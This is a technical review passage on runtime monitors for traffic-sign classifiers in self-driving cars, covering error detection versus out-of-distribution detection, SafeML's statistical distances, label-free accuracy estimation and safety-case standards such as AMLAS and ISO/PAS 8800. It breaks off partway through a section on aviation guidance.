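Developers disagree about what a monitor should detect. Out-of-distribution detectors flag images unlike the training data, because their developers expect the classifier to get those images wrong. Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the classifier's wrong answers, whether or not the image resembles the training data. They call detecting these errors out-of-model-scope detection.

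The difference is large even for a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. A system that received 10,000 images of each kind and rejected all the brightened ones would catch 1,960 wrong answers, but it would also discard 8,040 right ones and let through the 630 mistakes on ordinary images. People can also disagree about whether a moderately brightened photograph counts as unfamiliar.

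Guérin and colleagues measured this effect in 54 scenarios, using 27 test sets with two networks each. They simulated a detector that perfectly separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' wrong answers in at least half the tests. It missed more when the images involved changed conditions or deliberate attacks.

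The choice of goal also affected which real monitor looked best. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious of the six when the goal was to catch wrong answers, but not when it was to detect unfamiliar images. A carmaker that wants to catch wrong answers could therefore pick the wrong monitor if it relies on a ranking of out-of-distribution detectors.

Experiments by Guérin and colleagues support fitting a monitor only to the training images that the classifier gets right. Engineers usually fit it to all of them. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of wrong answers instead of 75%, with almost the same precision. nn-dependability-kit's monitor already leaves these images out.

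There is still a case for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a sign belongs to none of the 43 classes, every answer is wrong, so detecting that the sign is unfamiliar also detects a wrong answer. Engineers also can't measure how many wrong answers a monitor catches in conditions nobody has recorded, because they have no labelled examples of them. A right answer on a very strange image may be luck. Khokhar and colleagues accept that unknown inputs do not always lead to mistakes, but consider it sometimes safer to reject them.

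Guérin and colleagues partly address this objection by recommending that tests of error detection include unfamiliar images. More recent work has largely adopted their goal of detecting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

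The term "out of model scope" has since acquired a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper calls an image out of scope if that representation lacks the features the network normally relies on. By this definition, a monitor should reject an image of a stop sign if the classifier recognises the sign only from the pole and the street corner, even if the classification is correct. Guérin and colleagues would count rejecting a correct classification as a false alarm.

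Whichever goal engineers choose, most of these monitors need a threshold that is set before the car meets the conditions the monitor is supposed to guard against. Guérin and colleagues set this problem aside and gave each monitor the threshold that worked best on the test data, except for Outside-the-Box, which needs none. Ferreira and colleagues set their thresholds using only familiar data, as a carmaker would have to do for conditions it has never recorded. This probably explains part of why the monitors did poorly in their benchmark and much better in the papers that introduced them.

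## Comparing operating data with training data

A monitor that examines one image at a time can miss a gradual change. If the plastic over a camera slowly turns yellow, each photograph may look normal, but a week's photographs will differ as a group from the training data. SafeML, an open-source tool, checks for such differences by comparing the statistical distribution of a batch of images collected during operation with that of the training images.

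Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, designed the method to work with any classifier, without access to its internal workings. For the sign classifier, it has these steps:

1. Before use, train the classifier on trusted data and store, for each class, how the values of every feature are distributed. A feature is any number that describes the input, such as the brightness of one pixel.
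2. In use, collect unlabelled images in a buffer until there are enough for a comparison.
3. Classify the images and group them by predicted class.
4. Measure the distance between each group's distribution and the stored distribution for that class.
5. If the distance is small, accept the answers. If it is slightly too large, collect more images. If it is much too large, ask the driver to take over.

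Because of the grouping in step 3, the classifier's mistakes can increase the distance even in normal conditions. If the classifier labels many 80 km/h signs as 60 km/h signs, the 60 km/h group will contain images with an 8 where the training images have a 6.

### Four distances

SafeML compares cumulative distributions, which give the share of values up to each point x. Suppose a feature has the values 2, 3, 5 and 6 in four training images, and 4, 7, 8 and 9 in four images from the road:

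| x | Training values up to x | Road values up to x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap, which is 0.75 here. With F for the training data and G for the road data:

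KS distance = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

The Kuiper distance is the largest gap in one direction plus the largest gap in the other. It is also 0.75 here, because the road curve never rises above the training curve. The two distances differ when the road values have the same average as the training values but are more spread out. For training values of 4, 5, 6 and 7 and road values of 1, 2, 9 and 10, the KS distance is 0.5 and the Kuiper distance is 1.

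The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, which equals the average distance the training values would have to move to become the road values. In the table, 2 moves to 4, 3 to 7, 5 to 8 and 6 to 9, so the distance is (2 + 4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. Unlike the first two measures, it depends on the units and can exceed 1.

The Anderson–Darling distance gives extra weight to gaps near either end of the range. For two samples of equal size, with h as the share of all the values up to x:

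Anderson–Darling distance = sum over x of gap² / (4h(1 − h))

The sum leaves out the last value, where the gap is always zero. For the eight values in the table, it is about 1.87.

All four distances vary by chance. Two sets of four values drawn from the same distribution have a KS distance of 0.75 or more about 23% of the time. These chance distances shrink as the samples grow. If the training set is very large, the KS distance for 15 road images exceeds 0.34 by chance only 5% of the time, and for 50 images this 5% threshold falls to 0.19.

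### From error rate to distance

Aslansefat and colleagues derive SafeML from the error rate of a simple classifier. It has one feature and two equally common classes, and assigns values above a threshold T to class 1 and the rest to class 2. It therefore misclassifies the part of class 1 below T and the part of class 2 above it:

error = F₁(T) + (1 − F₂(T)) = 1 − (F₂(T) − F₁(T))

(With equally common classes, the right-hand side should be half as large. If the classes had identical distributions, this version would give an error of 100%, although guessing is right half the time.)

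In this formula, a larger gap between the curves means fewer errors. But the next formula in the derivation sets the error close to the largest gap:

error ≈ max over x of (F₂(x) − F₁(x))

The two formulas contradict each other. If the largest gap is at the threshold and equals 0.9, the first formula gives an error of 10% and the second gives 90%.

The reversal probably reflects a change in what the curves represent. In the first formula, they represent two classes that the classifier has to tell apart, so a large gap helps, whereas the monitor compares training and road data for the same class, so a large gap is a warning. The second formula suits this purpose, but it doesn't follow from the first, and only experiments can support it.

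The KS distance gives a lower limit on how much the operating data has changed. If 30% of the road images come from new conditions and the rest resemble the training data, the distance is at most 0.3, apart from chance variation. A distance of 0.3 therefore implies that at least 30% of the images have changed. The distance doesn't give the upper limit on errors that a safety case needs, because the classifier might get all of those images right or all of them wrong.

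### The 2020 experiments

The first tests used three artificial datasets, each with two features and two classes. In one of them, XOR, each class fills two diagonally opposite quarters of a square. The table compares the accuracies estimated from three of the distances with the lowest and average true accuracy over ten repetitions:

| Classifier | KS | Wasserstein | Anderson–Darling | Lowest true accuracy | Average true accuracy |
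|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Decision tree | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.931 | 0.959 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.987 |
| Support vector machine | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Random forest | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

For the four good classifiers, the estimates, especially those from the Anderson–Darling distance, were close to the true accuracies. But they hardly varied and didn't rank the classifiers correctly, so guessing 98% for each would have done about as well.

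The linear classifier is the more important test because it performs poorly. Its accuracy fell as low as 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, but every distance except Bhattacharyya gave an estimate between 0.76 and 0.99. On the circle data, the estimates for the linear classifier were also too high, by 0.25 to 0.50. Such errors are dangerous because a monitor that overestimates accuracy can hide a classifier's failure.

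The Bhattacharyya distance, which comes from an earlier step of the derivation, gave 0.15 for the linear classifier and 0.50 for the good ones. Its formula contains the factor √(P₁P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of the two classes. This factor cannot exceed 0.5, which probably explains why even a near-perfect match scored only 0.50.

The other distances missed the failure because they compare one feature at a time and cannot detect errors that show only in how features combine. Suppose the linear classifier divides the XOR square down the middle and assigns the right half to class 1. Its accuracy is 50%. In the training data, class 1 covers the full width of the square, so the KS distance for horizontal position is 0.5. The distance for vertical position is 0, because class 1 and the right half both cover the full height. The average is 0.25, which gives an estimated accuracy of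 75%, close to the published 77%. A classifier that swapped the two classes completely would always be wrong, yet both distances would be 0 and the estimated accuracy would be 100%.

Aslansefat and colleagues also used CICIDS2017, a collection of simulated network traffic that includes normal activity and several kinds of attack. They split the data at random 100 times and plotted the distances against accuracy. The Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best on one day's attacks. Those two and the KS distance did best on another day's, but all three varied a lot.

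For this data, they report a correlation between the distances and the class labels, not between the distances and accuracy. In a related plot, they used 1,500 samples of one class as the reference and measured how far later traffic differed from it. The distance rises when an attack begins, which is useful for detecting attacks, but a classifier that identified every attack would be 100% accurate while the distance was at its highest. The size of the correlation also depends on the arbitrary number that labels each type of attack. Later papers nevertheless cite the 2020 work as showing that distance correlates with accuracy.

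### Traffic signs and the size of the buffer

The next version, SafeML II, applies the method to images. In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021) trained a GTSRB classifier with 97.97% test accuracy. They turned each 30-by-30-pixel image into 900 red, 900 green and 900 blue values, and compared the values at each pixel position with those at the same position in the training images.

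SafeML II also calculates a p-value for each distance, the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least as large. It estimates this from 1,000 random resamples of the data and discards distances with a p-value of 0.05 or more. In a map of the differences for the 60 km/h sign, this removed much of the background and left mainly the sign. Some false differences will remain, because 2,700 comparisons at this threshold produce about 135 by chance.

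The classifier misclassified 15 of the 450 test images of this sign, and the buffer held 15 images. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) compared the misclassified images with random training images. A car couldn't fill its buffer with only misclassified images, because the correct answers aren't available to it. At this error rate, an ordinary buffer of 15 images would contain 0.5 misclassified images on average.

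Aslansefat and colleagues also compared their accuracy estimates with the lower bounds from an uncertainty wrapper for five kinds of sign. The Wasserstein estimate was closest to the true accuracy for three of the five. However, the wrapper's bound is supposed to lie below the true accuracy, so judging it by closeness puts it at a disadvantage.

SafeML II left the buffer size and thresholds to safety experts. Farhad and colleagues proposed calculating the buffer size with a power analysis, which finds how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a chosen probability. They tried it on a classifier of driving styles in CARLA, a driving simulator. The analysis gave at most 91 samples. They added a 30% margin and chose 120, which took four seconds to collect at 30 frames per second.

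Collecting 120 real images takes a long time because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the images need to show different signs. If 2% of signs are stop signs and a car passes one sign a minute, collecting images of 120 stop signs takes 100 hours of driving. A carmaker could pool images from many cars, but it would then be monitoring the fleet and not the conditions around one car.

Farhad and colleagues set the threshold by starting from the distances of misclassified data and raising it in small steps. In one test, the average KS distance was 0.083 for misclassified points and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. They then tested how well the threshold separated good batches from bad ones, counting a batch as good if its accuracy was at least 80% and as bad only if every answer was wrong. They excluded the batches in between, which are harder to judge, but the thresholds still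 worked much less well for the most dangerous driving style.

SafeML was tested on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with a classifier trained without one of the classes, so that it would make more mistakes. SafeML's statistical distances completely separated groups of right answers from groups of wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers came from the omitted class, so the result mainly shows that SafeML can detect a large group of unfamiliar signs.

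### Using the network's internal layers

Comparing pixels works poorly when a sign is slightly off centre, because the same pixel then shows a different part of it. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses values from the last layer of the network, reducing 100 of them to 11 combinations that retain at least 85% of the variation. These combinations separated ordinary from unfamiliar images better than pixels did.

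However, the monitor now depends on the classifier. If the network has never learned to respond to a detail, such as a new symbol on a sign, that detail may not affect the last layer, in which case the monitor can't detect it.

The same study replaces the fixed threshold with a calibrated estimate called SCUE. Its developers prepared batches of 50 images containing different proportions of right and wrong answers and fitted a curve from distance to error rate. In use, SCUE measures a batch's distance and reads an estimated error rate off the curve. They calibrated it on signs with artificial frost and fog. With the KS distance and a limit of 50% errors, the results were:

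| Conditions in the test | Batches rejected | Wrongly rejected | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Two kinds of blur | 13 | 5 | 0 |

SCUE still caught most of the bad batches in new conditions, but half of the alarms in frost and snow were false. The numbers are small, and a limit of 50% errors is very lenient for a car. In a batch of 50, a single mistake is an error rate of 2%, so this kind of monitor can detect a large drop in accuracy but not a decline from 99.9% to 99%.

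With the limit at 40% errors, the KS version of SCUE wrongly rejected 16 batches and missed 15 bad ones. The original SafeML threshold wrongly rejected 72 and missed 97, and a retuned threshold rejected none and missed 104. The published counts are inconsistent, which casts doubt on this apparently large improvement. The correctly rejected and missed batches should always add up to the same number of bad batches, but the total ranges from 104 to 164 across the distances and methods.

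*Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, a post from the Fraunhofer institute IESE, where several of SCUE's developers work, demonstrates SCUE on traffic signs and house numbers. The estimates were between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers. This was an easy test, since every answer a sign classifier gives for a house number is wrong. In a harder test with a person detector, the estimates were at most 0.15 for the detector's usual kind of photograph and about 0.44 for street scenes from another collection. The post doesn't compare that 0.44 with the detector's actual error rate on the street scenes, so the demonstration shows that SCUE detected a difference but not that its estimate was right.

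*StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) applies SafeML's distances to time-series forecasts. In *Q-SafeML*, Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) adapted SafeML to classifiers on quantum computers by comparing right answers with wrong ones, which requires labels. The strongest correlation with accuracy across four datasets was 0.54, which they note was not statistically significant.

### SafeML in a dynamic risk model

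*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines the SafeML alarm with other factors that determine whether a car is in danger. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The example is a platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles that follow a human driver. The network's variables include the speed limit read by the classifier, the SafeML alarm, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors.

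The network calculates probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last of these, the vehicle stops relying on the sign classifier and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. With a safe distance and good sensors, the published results come down to four cases:

| SafeML alarm | Speed compared with the limit as read | Fully safe | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|
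| No | Within | 42.5% | 4.1% |
| No | Above | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Yes | Within | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| Yes | Above | 3.0% | 42.5% |

Without SafeML, a vehicle that misread a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h could drive at 60 km/h with "fully safe" still its most likely state. When SafeML raises an alarm, "critical ML failure" becomes the most likely state, even if everything else looks normal. This use of a monitor is sensible because the car can respond to doubt about the sign before it exceeds the real limit. But the 54.1% is calculated from the probabilities in the model's tables, and the study doesn't check it against an observed failure rate.

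The alarm is the weaker part. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use it on single images, comparing each with the training images of the predicted class. A single photograph naturally has a narrower range of brightness than hundreds of photographs together, so the test may raise alarms for many ordinary images. The published examples include two alarms for a correctly read sign, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues report no overall false alarm rate. Their decision rule is ambiguous, because they write in one sentence that it requires a significant difference in all three colours and in the next that one colour is enough.

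A simpler model combines the tested failure rate with the probability of unsuitable conditions, as the uncertainty wrapper does. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector intended for Germany, in a car that may cross into France or meet a redesigned sign. Records from a fleet of cars give a probability of 0.0005 that a car is outside the intended conditions. If the failure rate within those conditions were 0.0001, the total would be about 0.0006. Most of the risk would then come from leaving the intended conditions, so further tests on German signs would hardly reduce the total.

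### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Two situations can produce the same images but different error rates. Suppose 30 of 100 images show a dirty sign that could be 60 or 80 km/h, and the classifier labels all 30 as 80. If the other 70 classifications are correct, the accuracy is 100% when all 30 signs are 80 km/h signs, but 70% when roadworks have replaced them with 60 km/h signs. Any method that uses only the images has to give the same accuracy estimate in both cases.

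This limit applies to all label-free methods. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* shows that when the images and their relation to the classes can both change freely, old labels and new unlabelled images do not determine how the classifier scores images from each true class. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that unlabelled data generally do not show which type of shift has occurred.

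SafeML can also raise alarms for harmless changes. If every photograph becomes slightly brighter, nearly every pixel distribution shifts, but the classifier may still classify every sign correctly. Larger buffers make these alarms more likely if the alarm depends on statistical significance. With 10,000 images, a KS distance of about 0.014 is significant at the 5% level, although such a small change may not affect accuracy. An engineer therefore needs a limit on the distance as well as on the p-value.

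Comparing batches would miss a single bad image in an otherwise normal batch. In a buffer of 50, one unusual image changes the cumulative distribution by at most 0.02, far below the 0.19 that chance often produces. Even nine unusual images change it by at most 0.18. A car would therefore still need a monitor that judges individual images to catch, for example, a stop sign hidden by a sticker.

### Other ways to estimate accuracy without labels

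Other methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's outputs instead of from distances between inputs. The simplest averages the highest softmax score for each image. If the average over 1,000 winter images is 0.97, the estimated accuracy is 97%. Another method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off so that the share of images scoring below it equals the error rate. If 2% of test images were misclassified and 2% scored below 0.80, the cut-off is 0.80. If 9% of winter images score below 0.80, the estimated error rate in winter is 9%.

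Both methods fail when the scores stop matching accuracy. In the heaviest snow in the CURE-TSR experiment, the calibration error exceeded 30%, so the average score could be off by that much. Both methods are still useful baselines because they need almost no extra computation. None of these SafeML image experiments compares its distances with these baselines, so it is unclear whether the distances add anything.

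*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* also estimates a trained classifier's accuracy from labelled images of the old conditions and unlabelled images of the new ones. It assumes covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between an image and its class does not. The replaced signs in the roadworks example break this assumption, because the same image then belongs to a different class.

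Label shift is the reverse case, in which the proportions of the classes change but the images within each class do not. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimates the new proportions under this assumption. In a simple version with two classes, suppose the classifier recognises 90% of stop signs and mistakes 1% of other signs for stop signs. If it now labels 4% of signs as stop signs, their true share r follows from:

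0.9r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.04, so r ≈ 3.4%

The overall error rate is then 0.1 × 3.4% + 0.01 × 96.6%, or about 1.3%. This calculation works well for a car that moves to a city with more stop signs, but not for snow, because snow changes the images within each class.

A few labels from the new conditions make the estimate much more trustworthy. Prediction-powered inference uses them to correct an estimate from many unlabelled images. Suppose the average score is 0.98 over 100,000 winter images. In a random sample of 400 that people have labelled, the average score is also 0.98 but the accuracy is only 0.95. The scores are therefore 3 points too high on average, and the corrected accuracy estimate is 95%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to cases where the labelled and unlabelled inputs have different distributions.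 Engineers then have to choose whether the estimate should describe all the inputs or only the unlabelled ones.

Estimating each class separately requires many labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* shows that the number of labels needed for class-specific prediction sets grows slightly faster than the number of classes and with the inverse square of the permitted error. Halving that error for the 43 kinds of sign therefore takes about four times as many labelled images.

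## How the results enter certification

For a perturbation loss or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to be of much use to an assessor, the carmaker has to state which claim about the sign classifier the number supports, what value would be acceptable, and why. A safety case records this reasoning, and several published templates help engineers write one.

### The argument of nn-dependability-kit

Cheng and colleagues drew their GSN diagram to show how the kit's functions contribute to a safety case. The top goal, G1, is that the network functions correctly. Assumptions A1 and A2 exclude faults in the software and hardware. The strategy is to argue for correctness in each phase of the network's life, and the branches end in ten items of evidence, numbered Sn1 to Sn10. They include:

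| Phase | Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation (G2) | The data cover all operating scenarios (G7) | Scenario k-projection coverage and the kit's proposals for new images (Sn1, Sn2) |
| Training and validation (G3) | Engineers understand the network's decisions (G10) | Interpretation precision (Sn5) and occlusion sensitivity (Sn6) |
| Testing and generalisation (G4) | The network performs well on test data | Ordinary performance measures (Sn7) |
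| Testing and generalisation (G4) | The network copes with known perturbations (G11) | Perturbation loss (Sn8) |
| Testing and generalisation (G4) | The network meets its formal specification (G12) | Formal verification (Sn9) |
| Operation (G5) | The system warns when no similar training case supports a decision | Neuron activation monitor (Sn10) |

The training branch also has goals for how often the network is right, overall and in each operating scenario (G8 and G9). An engineer who uses the diagram has to add limits to these goals, because without them an assessor cannot tell whether a failure rate of 0.48% counts as functioning correctly.

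Some assumptions apply to only one branch. Formal verification depends on assumption A3, which is that engineers can express their domain knowledge as a formal property. This is realistic for the network that chooses a vehicle to follow, but much less so for the sign classifier. The two interpretation metrics depend on assumption A5, which is that the network detects objects in images.

Another goal in the diagram is that the labels are correct (G6). The kit's packages calculate metrics, generate test cases, verify networks and monitor them, so evidence about the labels has to come from elsewhere, for example from a second person labelling a random sample. A1 and A2 also need separate support, such as conventional software testing and a fault injection study.

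The proof and the monitor can depend on each other. A deep image network is often too large to verify in full, so Cheng and colleagues advise engineers to verify only the last few layers. If those layers never produce a forbidden output for any values they receive, the whole network never produces one either. If this proof fails, the engineer runs the training data through the network, records the range of values that each neuron produces, and tries the proof again for those ranges only. The new proof holds only while the values stay within those ranges, so the monitor must check them during operation.

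In the kit's example, one neuron stays between −0.1 and 0.6 on all the training data. The new proof doesn't cover an image that gives this neuron a value of 0.7, so a monitor in the car has to check the ranges and warn about such images. The safety case should state that the proof depends on this monitor, and how often ordinary images fall outside the ranges.

### One branch for the sign classifier

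With the kit's published result for GTSRB at its foot, one branch of a safety case could look like this:

1. Goal: the classifier reads signs correctly in the conditions for which the carmaker approves it.
2. Strategy: argue separately about data preparation, training, testing and operation.
3. Goal for testing: known disturbances do not impair the classifier.
4. Evidence: under simulated haze and fog, the largest fall in the score is close to zero.

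In the same experiment, snow and FGSM attacks lowered the scores much more. A safety case that cited the fog result but left out the snow result would mislead the assessor. The carmaker could retrain the network and repeat the test, or exclude snow from the permitted conditions and give the car a way to detect it.

Assessors can write their doubts into the argument itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls such doubts "argument defeaters" and provides templates for them. Its developers held two workshops on defeaters with staff from the UK Ministry of Defence and its laboratory Dstl, and experts from the United States and Germany. For the fog result, an assessor might raise these:

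| Doubt | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Simulated fog may not resemble real fog | Labelled photographs taken in real fog |
| A small fall in the score is not the same as a low error rate | Error counts for each density of fog, with statistical bounds |
| Fog may coincide with darkness or a dirty lens | Tests of these combinations |
| The developers may have tuned the network on the test images | A second test set that they have never seen |
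| The tool may have calculated the result wrongly | An independent recalculation |
| The car may run a converted version of the network | The same tests on the car's processor |
| Nobody set a limit before the test | A dated limit derived from the hazard analysis |

The missing limit is probably the hardest to supply. Engineers can derive a tolerable rate of misread signs from a hazard analysis, but they can't easily derive a tolerable fall in a softmax score. An error rate measured in fog would therefore be better evidence for this branch. Perturbation loss could still help engineers find the conditions they need to test most thoroughly.

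### AMLAS, a fuller template

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a process for building a safety case while the network is still in development. It applies mainly to networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use. Each of the six stages ends with a GSN pattern that the team fills in with its own evidence:

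1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the car's safety requirements the classifier has to meet. If a map also supplies speed limits, the requirement on the classifier may be less strict.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into requirements that it can measure, such as a maximum rate of misread stop signs in each kind of weather.
3. **Data.** The team specifies and collects separate data for development, internal testing and verification.
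4. **Learning.** The developers train candidate networks, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen network, or prove properties of it.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network in the car, tests the whole system and plans for wrong answers.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case built with AMLAS for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, by the paper's count.

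The second stage fills the biggest gap in the kit's diagram. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing identifies pedestrians in their correct position. They translate this into a requirement for the network that an engineer can test directly. The box that the network draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

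The acceptable level of risk comes from outside AMLAS, for instance from an existing standard, experts or the performance of the current system. For a retinal classifier, Hawkins and colleagues compare the network with medical specialists. The network misclassified urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one specialist did so 20 times. Comparing the sign classifier with people who label single GTSRB images could be too lenient, because a driver sees each sign for several seconds and probably misreads far fewer signs than they do.

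Verification is stricter than in many experiments with these toolkits. Every safety requirement needs at least one test or proof. The developers must not see the verification data, because they might then fix the network for individual images instead of improving it in general. For a more critical system, a separate team or organisation may have to do the checking.

Proofs also need an explanation of why the formal property represents the original requirement. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that local robustness usually represents it. If a network tolerates changes of up to 0.06 in the pixel values of one image, an engineer still knows very little about how the network performs in rain.

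In the deployment stage, the team lists the assumptions behind its evidence and gives the system a way to check them. If the developers assumed daylight, a car could measure the light level and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. The team also predicts the network's mistakes and designs the system to tolerate them. For example, one pedestrian detector is required to be only 80% accurate, and the system improves on that by taking a majority vote over several frames.

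If errors were independent, the vote over five frames would be right 94.2% of the time, but errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. An assessor should therefore ask for the error rate of the complete vote, measured on real sequences.

A team could follow all six stages of AMLAS and still produce weak evidence. AMLAS leaves some difficult claims undeveloped, including that the test computer represents the car's hardware and that the verifier's model represents the trained network. Rounding errors and conversion between file formats can make either claim false. AMLAS also lists neuron coverage as an example of test evidence, although experiments have found it to be a poor predictor of how many faults a test finds.

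### Standards for cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a flipped bit or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. A classifier that misreads signs in snow because its training data contained no images of snow is a SOTIF problem.

In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found that neither ISO 26262 nor the preliminary version of ISO 21448 was sufficient for machine learning. ISO 26262 did not deal with the special features of machine learning, and the preliminary ISO 21448 had no strict criteria for unfamiliar inputs, manipulated images or uncertainty. They concluded that no certification method for machine-learning systems existed at the time.

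In 2022, ISO published a full edition of ISO 21448, which includes ways to select test scenarios. In October 2024, it registered a project for a new edition of part 7 of ISO 26262.

ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals specifically with AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it applies to both the snow and the flipped bit. Its table of contents lists sections on assurance arguments, categories of evidence, quantitative targets, and the design of metrics and thresholds.

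ISO/PAS 8800 does not focus on the details of particular techniques such as deep neural networks, so a carmaker that follows it will probably still have to choose and justify its own metrics for the sign classifier.

More specific guidance may follow. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a planned series of full standards. This part will define only terms and concepts. The German standards institute DIN also lists two technical reports that began as projects in June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The first report could eventually help a carmaker and an assessor agree on metrics.

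### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a cross-industry technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It names many of the methods that the toolkits provide, whereas the car standards leave much of the choice of methods open.

It has four criteria for test data, all based on the hazard analysis. The second column shows evidence that could meet them for the sign classifier:

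| Criterion | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Every dangerous scenario has data | A list of scenarios with the number of images for each |
| The data cover reasonable variations of each scenario | Combinatorial testing, such as scenario k-projection coverage |
| The data are large and diverse enough | Sample sizes calculated from the required failure rate |
| The results stay the same under variations that should not matter | Perturbation tests, searches for adversarial examples, or the safe radius |

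The safe radius is how much an input can change without being classified differently. TR 5469 calls the use of this radius an emerging discipline.

It suggests using uncertainty wrappers and monitors of inputs, outputs and neuron activations during operation. It warns that confidence scores need careful calibration, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high scores. Developers of a monitor should consider which faults it can detect, how those faults show up in use, how well competing monitors perform, and what the system will do after an alarm.

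It also suggests fault injection, although it describes the vulnerability of deep networks to soft errors as low. That fits experiments in which about 2% of random single-bit flips silently changed a correct answer. However, neutron beam tests suggest that testing with single-bit flips can make a network look safer than it is, so an assessor should not accept "low" without a figure for the actual hardware.

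According to TR 5469, a team can calculate a bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence level, provided that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data encountered in use. The statistical tools calculate such bounds under the same condition.

Another recommendation is to include rare but dangerous events in the data in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. This makes a test more sensitive to serious mistakes, but engineers must then re-weight the results by the operational profile to estimate the failure rate on the road. A safety case that uses such a test set should give both the test error and the re-weighted failure rate.

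The testing company Nemko points out that nothing in a technical report is mandatory. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for part 1, engineers will use it together with existing functional safety standards. It will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI that helps develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

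Dunn and colleagues, who include two of SafeML's inventors, report that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, also cites SafeML. The citation suggests that the specification's writers considered the method relevant, but it does not give a carmaker a suitable threshold or show that the method works for a particular classifier.

### Aviation

DO-178C, the main document for aircraft software, relies partly on structural coverage. Tambon and colleagues give the example of modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests of the conditions behind each decision in the code. If a program brakes when "obstacle ahead" and "speed above 10" are both true, testers have to show that each condition can change the result. A trained network has no such readable conditions, and neuron coverage has not proved an adequate replacement.

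The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed an alternative called Overarching Properties. It has three parts:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is the behaviour that people actually want.
- Correctness: the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
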